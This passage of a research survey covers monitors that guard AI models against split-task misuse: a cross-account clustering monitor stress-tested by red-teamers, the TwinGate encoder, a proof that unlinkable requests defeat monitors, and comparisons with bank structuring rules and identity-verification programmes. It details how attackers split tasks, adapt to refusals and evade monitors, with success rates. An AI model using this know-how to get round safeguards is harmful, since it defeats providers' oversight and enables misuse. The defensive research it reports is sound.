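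The exercises also measure misuse uplift. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it passed jobs to GPT-5.2. GLM-5, a stronger free model, solved 90% alone and 90% to 100% with GPT-5.2's help. On these tasks, a monitor on GPT-5.2 would therefore have prevented very little misuse by an attacker who can run GLM-5.

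### Two months of attacks by testers

Brown and colleagues next had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The testers made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user identities. They had far more information than a real attacker, since they could see the suspicion scores and which cluster each request had joined. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again. The researchers chose exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve and the weaker attacking models generally could not, so that success would mean the guarded model had helped.

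The testers found two kinds of failure. In the first, related requests ended up in neighbouring clusters, so each cluster held only part of the evidence and the second model was brought in late. The researchers changed the monitor to consider a set of related clusters around each request. In the second, ambiguous excerpts stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and made later innocent requests look suspicious. The monitor now removes duplicates, ranks the remaining excerpts and passes on only the most suspicious. The first change makes this ranking more important, because gathering evidence from more clusters also brings in more excerpts from innocent people.

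Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built to detect, because people developing a jailbreak try many variants and reuse them across accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions, but extra history within a single conversation helped only at first. It caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 in which they tried to mislead the second model.

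Brown and colleagues do not present the monitor as a solution, and acknowledge that an attacker who works hard at concealment can still complete part of a task. In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that a design based on this monitor stopped standard attacks that refine a jailbreak by repeated trial, but was inadequate against attackers who adapted to it.

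### TwinGate: learning which requests belong together

Clusters group similar requests, but the pieces of a task need not be similar. Someone could also work out Dana's salary from the team's total wage bill and the pay grades of the other four members, and a question about the wage bill does not look much like one about pay grades.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, try to learn such connections from examples. They assume that the provider has no reliable account information at all, so every request goes into one common history. They trained a small language model, called an encoder, on the pieces of thousands of harmful goals, so that pieces of the same goal would get similar vectors however different their wording. For a harmful piece i with vector zᵢ, the training minimises

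Lᵢ = − average over p of log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ].

Here p runs over the other texts in the training batch that belong to the same goal as text i, j runs over every text in the batch except i, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates near vectors from far ones. The product zᵢ·zₚ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The loss therefore falls when vectors for the same goal move closer together and when other vectors move away from them.

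Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j. The training pushes them away from the harmful pieces but doesn't pull them towards one another, because harmless questions can be about anything and there is no reason to group them in one region. When the researchers also pulled the harmless requests together, detection collapsed.

In use, TwinGate compares each new request with the whole stored history. A second encoder, which has had no such training, first searches for an earlier request with nearly the same literal meaning. If it finds one, TwinGate repeats the verdict it gave that request. Otherwise, the trained encoder finds the earlier request with the most similar purpose, and TwinGate blocks the new one if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

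One match is enough to trigger a block, so the first piece of an attack normally gets through, but the second may be blocked. In one test, the first block came on average at piece 2.65, and the system caught 77% of harmful goals. Requiring two matches lowered the catch rate to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

In the main test, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful goals that were not in its training data, while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Brown and colleagues' test had a false-flag rate of 1.47%, but that rate counts conversations rather than requests. If errors are independent, a conversation of seven or eight harmless requests has about a 1.5% chance of at least one false flag at TwinGate's rate. The two rates are then about equal, though the comparison is rough because the tests used such different data.

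The more important difference is that nobody, human or machine, reads the evidence before TwinGate blocks a request. A student whose question resembles part of somebody else's attack is refused because of that resemblance alone. How often this happens depends on how many innocent people ask about dangerous subjects, and the test data probably included few such questions. Sun, Li and colleagues took the harmful goals from collections of harmful requests and the harmless ones mostly from general instruction sets, after removing anything a safety classifier had flagged. An encoder could do well on this data partly by recognising dangerous subjects, without learning which pieces belong together.

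They also replaced the trained encoder with DeBERTa, a larger general-purpose model, which did far worse. They concluded that similarity of meaning alone cannot connect the pieces of a split task, which would be a problem for Brown and colleagues' clusters, because those rely on it. But DeBERTa's developers did not train it to compare whole sentences, and a current embedding model would probably have done better.

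TwinGate is fast because it leaves out the second language model. On four graphics processors it handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 300 milliseconds. Memory is a tighter limit. One processor could hold about 6 million past requests, which is an hour of traffic at full speed. When the system merged similar old entries, it kept most of its accuracy with a store a quarter the size of the traffic, so one processor could cover about four hours. A large provider would need many more processors to store even a week of requests.

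### Ordinary users who act alike

Both designs work only if attackers stand out from groups of innocent users. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses real chat logs to measure how much innocent users resemble one another. It studies a different attack, in which companies copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts, but the provider has the same difficulty telling which accounts are working together.

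Innocent users often send similar requests. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. A monitor that looks for unusually similar accounts can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. In Khilar's simulations, customers who were only running a standard mathematics test through three or ten accounts set off the detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did. No detector was both reliable and sensitive enough to use when colluding accounts made up 2.5% of the total or less.

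Brown and colleagues' monitor still caught most campaigns when only about 1% of conversations were harmful, probably because the steps of a hacking campaign tend to look suspicious as well as resemble each other. Requests used to copy a model are harmless in content, so Khilar could detect them only by their similarity. The tests also differ in other ways. For example, Khilar allowed far fewer false alarms.

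The detector was much more useful when the provider already knew some of the accounts. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered at least 96% of them, although this result assumed a known campaign size and used thresholds set on the test data. Providers often do know some of the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI laboratories that copied Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company traced them through internet addresses and other technical details of the requests, and one laboratory's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic adds that it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but does not explain how they work or how often they are wrong.

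The cybersecurity checks that OpenAI describes are narrower, applying their thresholds to one end user or one organisation at a time. This avoids blaming a stranger for someone else's requests, but if a campaign is spread over several organisations, each one's requests are counted separately. To combine the counts, the provider would need either technical traces like those in the Claude case or distinctive similarities between the requests. Khilar proves that if the provider has only the requests to go on, and a campaign's requests follow the same pattern as those of some innocent group, no monitor can reliably catch the campaign without also flagging the group.

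## A proved limit: requests that the provider cannot link

Khilar's proof concerned companies that copy a model. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues proved a similar limit for split tasks. This limit depends only on what a monitor can observe, so it also applies to future monitors, however capable they are.

### Linkable groups and access coalitions

A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for instance because they come from one account or share payment details. An access coalition is one person, or several people working together, who can pool all the answers they receive.

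Linkable groups and coalitions often don't match. The reseller's relay that Anthropic found in one of its biology cases was a single linkable group containing more than a dozen unrelated customers, so it held many coalitions. A person who asks the two questions about Dana's team from two unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over two groups. The provider sees only the groups, even though whether Dana's salary leaks depends on the coalition.

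### The two-worlds argument

Suppose one account asks the company's chatbot for the average salary in Dana's team. A day later, another account asks for the average salary of the four team members other than Dana. The provider has found nothing that connects the accounts.

In the pooled world, a nosy colleague opened both accounts and will do the subtraction. In the separate world, one account belongs to a payroll officer writing a monthly report and the other to a manager who wants to give the four a raise, and they never compare notes. The argument then runs as follows:

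1. The provider's record is identical in both worlds. It contains the same words in the same order, at the same times, from accounts with the same details.
2. A monitor decides on the basis of this record, its own earlier decisions and perhaps some random numbers. If it draws the same random numbers in both worlds, it makes the same decision about the first question. The record is then still identical when the second question arrives, so it makes the same decision again, and so on for any number of requests.
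3. The worlds differ only in what people do with the answers after receiving them.
4. If the monitor lets both answers through, the colleague learns Dana's salary in the pooled world and nobody learns it in the separate world. Nothing in the record shows which has happened.

A monitor that blocks one of the questions protects Dana in both worlds. In the separate world, though, it needlessly refuses the payroll officer or the manager and does not detect the mistake.

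Taken alone, this is less damaging than it sounds, because an innocent case can look exactly like a guilty one to almost any detector. The practical question is how often that happens. If two accounts run by one person usually resembled each other more than two accounts run by different people, a monitor could use that resemblance to guess which accounts belong together. Sun and colleagues allow the monitor to use every such correlation.

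The stronger results also assume role exchangeability. This means that when one of the requests for a piece of a forbidden task comes from the attacker, each of those requests is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the monitor can see. Brown and colleagues' tests of their cross-account monitor did not meet this condition, because the attackers' requests tended to look more suspicious than other people's.

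### Which evidence can separate the worlds

Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender to show that a cleverer monitor would not escape the limit. This defender has the complete history, exact labels for the linkable groups and unlimited computing power. It also knows exactly which pieces of which forbidden tasks each request would supply, but not where the answers go. No real monitor that works from the same record can do better, because the ideal defender could always imitate it.

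Better classifiers and embeddings cannot reveal whether one person asked both questions. A classifier's score, an embedding, a draft of the answer and the model's internal state while writing it are all computed from the record. The record is the same in both worlds, so the results are the same too, or have the same spread if chance plays a part. This is a case of the data-processing inequality in information theory, by which processing cannot add information that the data did not contain. A good embedding could still reveal that both questions concern Dana's team.

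The provider could tell the worlds apart with evidence from outside the record, such as a staff directory showing that both accounts belong to the same employee. Sun and colleagues also mention reputation, payment, trustworthy reports of what happened afterwards, and records of who received an answer.

The proof also does not rule out changing the answers. If the chatbot rounded every average to the nearest 5,000, it would still answer 60,000 and 55,000, but Dana's salary could be anything from 57,500 to 102,500. The payroll officer's report would become less precise too.

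### One attempt: regulars and strangers

A provider that cannot tell an attacker's requests from those of honest users can still block some requests, but some of the blocked requests will be innocent. How much protection this gives depends on how many honest people ask for the same things as the attacker.

Suppose that the attacker asks each question once and doesn't react to refusals. Nine honest people also ask for the team average, and three ask for the average without Dana. To be sure of blocking the attacker's request for the average without Dana, the monitor has to block all three honest requests for it as well. To block the attacker's request a third of the time, the monitor has to block the honest ones a third of the time, so it blocks one honest request on average. Blocking requests for the team average at the same rate would affect three times as many honest requests. Since the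 attacker needs both answers, the monitor should concentrate on blocking requests for the average without Dana.

Let D be the number of honest requests for the cheapest piece, added up over all the tasks that the provider wants to protect. Let B be the number of honest requests it is willing to block on average. Under role exchangeability, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can guarantee for every task is

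1 − B/D, or 0 if that is negative.

With D at 3 and B at 1, the attacker succeeds two times in three. In the dataset that Sun and colleagues built, D is 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests, so stopping every attack means wrongly blocking 17.5% of them. A provider that would tolerate only 1%, and wanted to protect every task equally, could stop fewer than 6% of attacks. (Protecting only the cheapest quarter of the tasks would cost 2.2%.)

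The monitor can do much better if honest users keep returning from accounts it recognises. The payroll officer uses the same account every month, so the monitor can block the first request for the chosen piece from any unfamiliar account and trust the accounts it knows. The attacker's new account is refused the piece, and the payroll officer is refused only once. In the most favourable arrangement of the dataset, this rule stopped every attack while blocking 0.8% of the honest requests.

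In the least favourable arrangement, every honest user also appears new to the provider, and the share of honest requests blocked returns to 17.5%. Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random arrangements in between. With 1% of honest requests blocked, the median attack success rate was 80%, and in most arrangements it was between 36% and 91%.

Real services have both kinds of user. A business that has sent similar requests from one account for years is a regular. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that relay people's prompts to AI providers after removing internet addresses and other identifying details. These companies' customers look like strangers to the provider, though they may have good reasons for wanting privacy.

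Online communities have long had a similar problem. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises a result by Friedman and Resnick that a community has to distrust newcomers when pseudonyms are easy to create, and that this distrust is inefficient. In the salary example, a payroll officer in her first week would face that distrust.

### What repeated attempts change

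A rule that trusts regulars needs some way for newcomers to become regulars, and an attacker who can keep trying may eventually get in the same way. More generally, let r₁, r₂ and so on be the chances that a well-chosen request for each piece gets through. If the attacker has R independent attempts at each piece, the chance of collecting them all is

[1 − (1 − r₁)ᴿ] × [1 − (1 − r₂)ᴿ] × …

If an attacker needs two pieces and has a 30% chance of getting each one per attempt, they get both 9% of the time with one attempt at each piece, 69% with five and 94% with ten. The provider can stop this rise only by making the chance zero for at least one piece. Where honest requests look the same as the attacker's, that means refusing everyone who asks for that piece.

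Honest people try again too, so refusing one newcomer persistently can produce several wrongful blocks. If β is the share of honest requests blocked and d is the share of honest users whom the monitor must turn away to stop every attack, the lowest achievable success rate becomes

1 − β / (d × [R − (R − 1)β]), or 0 if that is negative.

In the arrangement with regulars, d is 0.8%. If β is capped at 1%, the attacker fails completely with one attempt, but succeeds 37% of the time with two and 92% with sixteen.

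However, this deterioration depends on how one counts the harm to honest users. The formula counts every refusal separately, so a payroll officer refused sixteen times counts sixteen times. Sun and colleagues also derive the trade-off when each honest user counts once, and only if every attempt is refused. If f is the share of honest users turned away like this, the lowest success rate is 1 − f/d, regardless of the number of attempts. Retries would therefore weaken a provider's protection much less than the first formula suggests, if the provider is prepared to turn away some honest newcomers for good.

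An attacker also learns more from refusals than the provider does. The attacker sees which requests get through, but a provider that blocks a request doesn't learn whether it stopped a thief or a payroll officer. In simulations against monitors that did not change, an attacker who learned only from whether each request was allowed reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted.

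### Ten policies on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues started from the 262 synthetic, sandboxed programming tasks that an attacker had completed by splitting. They kept the 91 tasks, with 365 pieces in total, for which every piece had at least ten harmless counterparts. Language models wrote these counterparts as requests for the same function in an innocent setting. A counterpart qualified only if the service's answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. This produced 11,393 matched harmless requests, and the researchers added 1.5 million ordinary ones, mostly from real chatbot conversations.

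In each run, the researchers assigned one of the matching requests to the attacker and the others to honest users. They rotated these roles without changing the text, so no monitor could succeed by learning the attacker's wording. But the rotation also makes the roles interchangeable by design, so the experiment cannot show whether real attackers are as hard to distinguish from honest users.

One side result gives this assumption some support. Each harmless counterpart began with the same 162 characters of boilerplate, so a simple word-pattern classifier could distinguish the counterparts from the original attack requests almost perfectly. After the researchers removed the boilerplate, none of the eight monitors' scores distinguished the two groups with an AUC above 0.55. However, the models had written the counterparts by rewriting the attack requests, so a resemblance is unsurprising.

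A policy was acceptable if it wrongly blocked at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and at most 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on separate tasks, then tested it on 21 of the 91 tasks and on 23 further tasks of kinds that no monitor had seen. All ten policies met the 0.5% cap, so the table gives wrongful-block rates only for the matched requests. One of the ten policies is no defence, and another has perfect knowledge that no real monitor would have.

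| Policy | Attack success, familiar kinds | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, new kinds | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian (safety classifier) | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
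| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with a list of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with a ledger of functions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy that respected the caps brought attack success below 97%. The running summary blocked nearly two thirds of the matched harmless requests, so its results on new kinds of task are less impressive than they look.

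The rows for practical monitors are weak evidence about how good such monitors could be. Four of these monitors relied on a language model with only 2 billion parameters, which read at most 400 characters of each request. The harmless counterparts were typically over 6,000 characters long, and in nearly all of them the part the model read ended before the actual request began. The row for clusters across accounts imitates the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, but for this reason it is little evidence about how good their monitor is.

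TwinGate was similarly handicapped because it received less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers fixed this, its scores distinguished protected pieces from ordinary chat (AUC 0.78) but not attack requests from their harmless counterparts (0.50), and it still blocked nothing within the caps. Bowen Sun was the lead author of both papers. TwinGate had done far better in Sun, Li and colleagues' own April test, probably in part because few of the harmless requests there were for the same things the attackers wanted.

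The row for perfect recognition is the most informative, because neither a small model nor truncated text can explain the result. With one ledger for all traffic, this policy stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. Some of those blocks occurred because the policy had to decide before seeing later requests. With hindsight, it could have stopped every attack by blocking only 17% of the harmless requests. With a separate ledger for each linkable group, the policy blocked no honest users, but it also stopped no attacks that used a fresh identity for each request. A reference monitor that knew where every answer went, included for comparison, stopped every attack and wrongly blocked nothing.

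Whether blocking a quarter of the matched requests counts as failure depends on the cap. In one replay those requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic, so blocking a quarter of them meant refusing about one harmless request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues object that this average can understate the burden on harmless users, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the measured refusal rate without changing which attacks succeed. The refusals would also all affect the few people who need those functions, which is a good reason for a strict cap on refusals of ordinary programming help. For tasks that could cause mass deaths, a provider might reasonably accept these refusals, but it would also need a complete list of the forbidden tasks and their pieces, which no provider has.

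Attacks were also easier to stop when fewer honest people wanted the same pieces. On the new kinds of task, with one harmless counterpart for each attack request, the running summary stayed within the caps and held attack success to 40% on the first attempt and 84% within five attempts. With between eleven and twelve counterparts per attack request, at least 99% of attacks got past every acceptable policy on the first attempt, and all of them did within two.

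The researchers also checked that their benchmark could register a successful defense. In that set-up, matching requests to known pieces stopped every attack on the first attempt within the caps. When one retry was allowed, 99% of attacks succeeded.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The worst case requires identities that cost little and cannot be traced. *Identity Amortization* (2026) cites John Douceur's result that a system without a central authority cannot in general stop one party from posing as many. An AI company is a central authority and can ask who its customers are, so it has some control over how far this requirement is met.

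Real attackers have obtained identities in bulk, but they have left traces. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts that were banned, and mixed the traffic of laboratories copying Claude with that of unrelated customers. Anthropic still caught one laboratory's campaign while it was under way, but that campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges. Someone splitting a task into five requests would leave far less to compare.

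Requests that look unlinkable may still be linked by their text. Pham and colleagues tried to match anonymous conversations to authors whose earlier conversations they already had. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of programmers and about 10% of general chatbot users, and tools that rewrite text to hide its author made little difference. But the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of people whose earlier conversations the researchers did not have. That error rate is far too high for automatic blocking, though the method might help an investigator who has other evidence.

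The assumption about retries depends largely on the one about identities. The proof that success approaches certainty assumes that earlier attempts don't affect how the service treats later ones, but a real provider can suspend an account or become stricter after a refusal. Suspension achieves little if the same person can return under a new identity. A loose limit on retries would not have helped in the experiment either, because one retry was often enough.

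Finally, the model assumes that the provider has no control over what people do with the answers. Database designers have sometimes assumed the opposite. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a system that gives each analyst a separate allowance of queries and assumes that analysts do not collude. *DProvDB* (2023) covers analysts whom the law forbids to share answers, but it also limits what they could learn if they shared them anyway. Rules against sharing answers are more credible for known employees and contractors than for anonymous customers.

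An AI provider has more control when its own agent carries out the harmful step. If a user asks an agent to work out Dana's salary and print it in the staff newsletter, the agent combines the two averages inside the service, where a monitor can see it happen. Sun and colleagues treat trustworthy records of what an agent did as a new kind of evidence, which their proof does not cover. A chatbot that only supplies the averages produces no such record.

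## Identity checks: bank rules on split deposits and verified access to AI models

Sun and colleagues proved that if a provider cannot link requests, it cannot stop split tasks without also refusing honest users, so the obvious remedy is to identify customers. American banks have had to do this for decades, partly because some people split cash deposits to stay below a reporting threshold.

### How a bank adds up deposits

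A US bank must report every cash deposit or withdrawal above $10,000 to the Treasury, which set that threshold in 1972. Some customers split large sums into smaller ones, so in 1987 the Treasury also told banks to add related transactions together. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to combine all the cash that one person deposits on one business day across its US branches, if it knows that the transactions belong together.

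Suppose a customer pays in $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon. Neither deposit needs a report on its own, but the $11,000 total does. The bank can add them up only if staff at both branches recorded who made each deposit. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, an FFIEC manual for bank examiners, says that for a reported transaction, staff must check an identity document and write down its details. A note that the person is a "known customer" is not enough. The bank also records on whose behalf the person is acting and keeps a copy of the report for five years.

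Someone who spreads cash deposits over several days or banks may never trigger a cash report. Congress therefore made it an offence, called structuring, to arrange cash transactions to avoid these reports, whatever the amounts and however many days or banks are involved. The offence can apply even if the money is legal, but the government must prove that the person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. A bank teller cannot see what a customer intends, so a bank that suspects structuring files a suspicious activity report and leaves investigators to determine intent.

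A bank needs no customer history to spot a single deposit of $20,000, but it must know who made separate deposits to add them up. It is unlikely to suspect structuring over several days unless it has kept records of the earlier deposits.

Even then, a bank cannot always tell who counts as one customer. It should presume that two companies with the same owner are independent, but it may combine their transactions if it finds that they are really one business, for instance because they share staff and an address and pay each other's bills.

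Banks still have an easier job than AI providers. Once a bank knows who made the deposits, it only has to add them up, because every dollar counts the same. A provider that knows one person asked both questions about Dana's team still has to notice that the answers together reveal her salary. A bank can also add up the deposits after they go through, since it has 15 days to file a report. A provider has to decide before it gives the second answer.

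### What the reports cost, and whom they catch

Banks and other firms filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in one year, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4% of ten years' cash reports through FinCEN's portal. That figure leaves out agencies that keep their own copies of the data, but even with those included, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023. Part of the problem is that nobody has adjusted the reporting threshold for inflation. Adjusting it would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year.

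Adding up transactions is among the harder parts of the work. Bank staff told GAO that they cannot predict whether someone at the counter will return later the same day, so they do not know when to start recording names. One large bank starts at $500, some banks record everyone, and three large banks record names only above $10,000. An AI provider would face the same choice about which harmless requests to keep. Combined reports can also become unwieldy. One bank had seen reports naming more than 750 parties, and some investigators complained that large reports lump unrelated transactions together.

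An estimated 91% of police agencies with direct access to the cash reports called them important to their work, but 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, most of them just as efficiently. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, about 12% of the criminal investigations opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report of some kind, according to FinCEN. Nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report, so cash reports started only about one investigation in a hundred.

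The better argument for the cash reports, which officials made to GAO, is that criminals who know about the rule change their behaviour to avoid it, and this makes them easier to catch in other ways. Financial institutions flagged suspected structuring more than 900,000 times a year between 2019 and 2023.

Acting too quickly on a flag for structuring can do real harm. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who audits the IRS, examined cases in which investigators had seized money over suspected structuring. The auditors could tell where the money came from in 278 investigations, and in 91% of those the owners had obtained it legally. The government kept $17.1 million in 231 of these legal-source cases. Agents had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits, and they usually interviewed the owners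 only after taking the money. In 54 investigations the owners offered a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that anyone had considered it.

Not all of these were strictly false positives, because structuring is a crime even with legally earned money and some of the owners may have done it. The auditors also looked only at seizures, so their figures cannot show how many of the banks' flags were wrong. But the IRS ran the seizure programme to disrupt criminal enterprises, and a pattern of deposits was apparently poor evidence of one. In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing such cases except in special circumstances.

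According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department may raise the thresholds and consider how long a bank has known a customer. Trusting established customers more would resemble the rule in Sun and colleagues' experiments of trusting regular accounts and blocking strangers, and it would have the same drawback for honest newcomers.

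### Who gets verified access to AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic use identity checks mainly to decide who gets more help. Both run programmes for people whose work requires answers that the standard safeguards would block, and those safeguards still apply to everyone else.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* recounts. The programme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak and has two tiers. In late November 2026 OpenAI described them roughly as follows:

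| | Not verified | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | – | Individuals, businesses, governments | Businesses |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |

Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government document. Since October 2026, individuals have also needed a physical security key to keep their access. Organisations go through a separate review, in which OpenAI may ask about their security expertise and planned defensive work.

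After approval, an administrator or user must still switch on the reduced refusals. Some safeguards remain, and users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They also may not resell the access or build it into a product for their own customers. This restriction makes it easier to link related requests, because a reseller's account mixes requests from unrelated people. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and accepts requests only from network addresses the organisation has registered.

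Anthropic began by giving about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could look for flaws in important software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, each of which had to meet security requirements. A week later the company released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it gave existing partners Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

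The same division continued in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 as generally available and Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners. Security teams and life scientists can apply through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### What verification can do about split tasks

Security professionals ask many of the questions that attackers ask, so stricter safeguards affect them most. If a provider knows who the professionals are, it can refuse more requests from unverified users without blocking defensive work. A rule that trusts familiar accounts, like the one Sun and colleagues tested, works best when few honest users look new, and verification could let the provider treat a new user as familiar from the first day.

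Verification also makes a ban harder to escape. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, the platform's operator was back within days of a ban. Returning would have been harder if each new account had required another person with genuine identity documents. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its own checks are meant to reduce the risk in combination with other safeguards, and it does not expect them to prevent all misuse.

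An attacker who splits a task has no reason to apply to a voluntary programme that offers fewer refusals, because each piece already passes the standard safeguards. Verification helps here only if the provider also restricts what unverified people can get, or requires everybody to identify themselves. Even universal checks would miss two verified colleagues who each asked one question about Dana's team and then compared the answers.

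### Who is left out

Who fails the identity check matters more when a provider places tighter limits on unverified users. Daybreak is not available in every region, and independent researchers, however skilled, normally cannot apply for the Red tier. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override an individual's failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. In one case, the company removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical error, then made them reapply with no guarantee of approval.

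*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher's post on OpenAI's forum, describes such a refusal. The researcher passed the identity check, but OpenAI still refused access, and support staff could not escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. This is one user's account, and the cause may have been a software fault, but a fault that nobody can correct keeps an applicant out just as a rejection would.

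A verified account is also worth stealing. The required security key makes theft harder because its login secret cannot leave the device, and OpenAI does not accept a passkey saved on a phone instead. The key does not protect against a verified user who lends out the account or turns out to be a criminal. Anthropic's approach of choosing partners may not keep out all unauthorised users either. Feedbagel's news aggregator page *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* carries a headline about unauthorised users gaining access to Mythos.

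Honest users lose their anonymity too. A provider that checks identity can attach a name to every question about a software flaw or a dangerous virus, and it could later leak those records or have to hand them to a court. But privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues mention, could prove that two requests come from the same verified person without revealing who it is. The wording of the requests might still give the person away, as it often did in Pham and colleagues' tests on programmers.

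### Several providers, and models that nobody watches

Suppose Dana's employer used chatbots from two suppliers. A colleague could ask each chatbot for one average, using his real name both times, and neither supplier would see both requests.

Banks have the same problem, since each adds up only its own customers' deposits, but US law gives them ways to share information. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so with one another when they suspect money laundering or terrorism. Firms mentioned this arrangement in about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, about 1.4% of the total. Police can also send the names of suspects to nearly 14,000 institutions through FinCEN. They asked about 6,883 people and organisations that year and received 64,259 matches.

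AI companies have shared findings in particular cases. For example, Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign through a tip from OpenAI. A system like the one for police inquiries could help them trace a known suspect's other accounts. It would not help much with the colleague, because nobody suspects him until someone compares the two questions. To make such comparisons routinely, the companies would have to pool their customers' questions, and a person's questions to a chatbot can reveal far more than the size of a cash deposit does.

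Identity checks have no effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. As these models improve, attackers need identity-checked models for fewer tasks. In Brown and colleagues' hacking exercises, someone who could run GLM-5 already had little use for GPT-5.2, so even a perfect identity check on GPT-5.2 would have achieved little.

The checks therefore matter most for abilities that free models still lack, and only until those models gain them. Anthropic similarly described Project Glasswing as a head start for defenders.

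## Database query auditing: a gate that checks the whole history

Knowing that the same person asked two questions does not show whether the answers can be combined to reveal protected information. By 1982, database researchers could check this exactly for sums and averages over a fixed table. They used a query auditor, a program that records every question the database has answered and refuses a new one if its answer, combined with all the earlier ones, would determine a protected value.

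Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, had already defined what such a program has to prevent. A series of answers compromises a database if some person's value, which the user did not know beforehand, is the same in every possible database that would give those answers.

Their example has nine political donors and twelve published donation totals. Each total covers three donors who share an industry, a party, a region or a level of government favour. Subtracting one total from another never isolates a single donor, because every group has three members, but the twelve totals together determine all nine donations.

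Simpler rules do not solve the problem. A minimum group size of four would let both questions about Dana's team through, and *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) reports wide agreement that users can easily get round such minimums. A limit on how far groups may overlap would stop the subtraction, but it would also stop a hospital from publishing figures for all its patients and for those on one treatment. Even then, the limit would only delay a determined user. Dobkin and colleagues proved that if every group has ten people and no two groups share more than one, a user needs at least 10 questions to discover somebody's value. In a database of 91 people or more, 19 well-chosen questions are enough.

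### Salaries as rows of a matrix

Let x₁ to x₅ be the salaries in Dana's team, with Dana's as x₅. A user who knows the size of each group can turn averages into sums, so the two answers amount to two equations. The row beside each equation has a 1 for every person the question covers and a 0 for everyone else:

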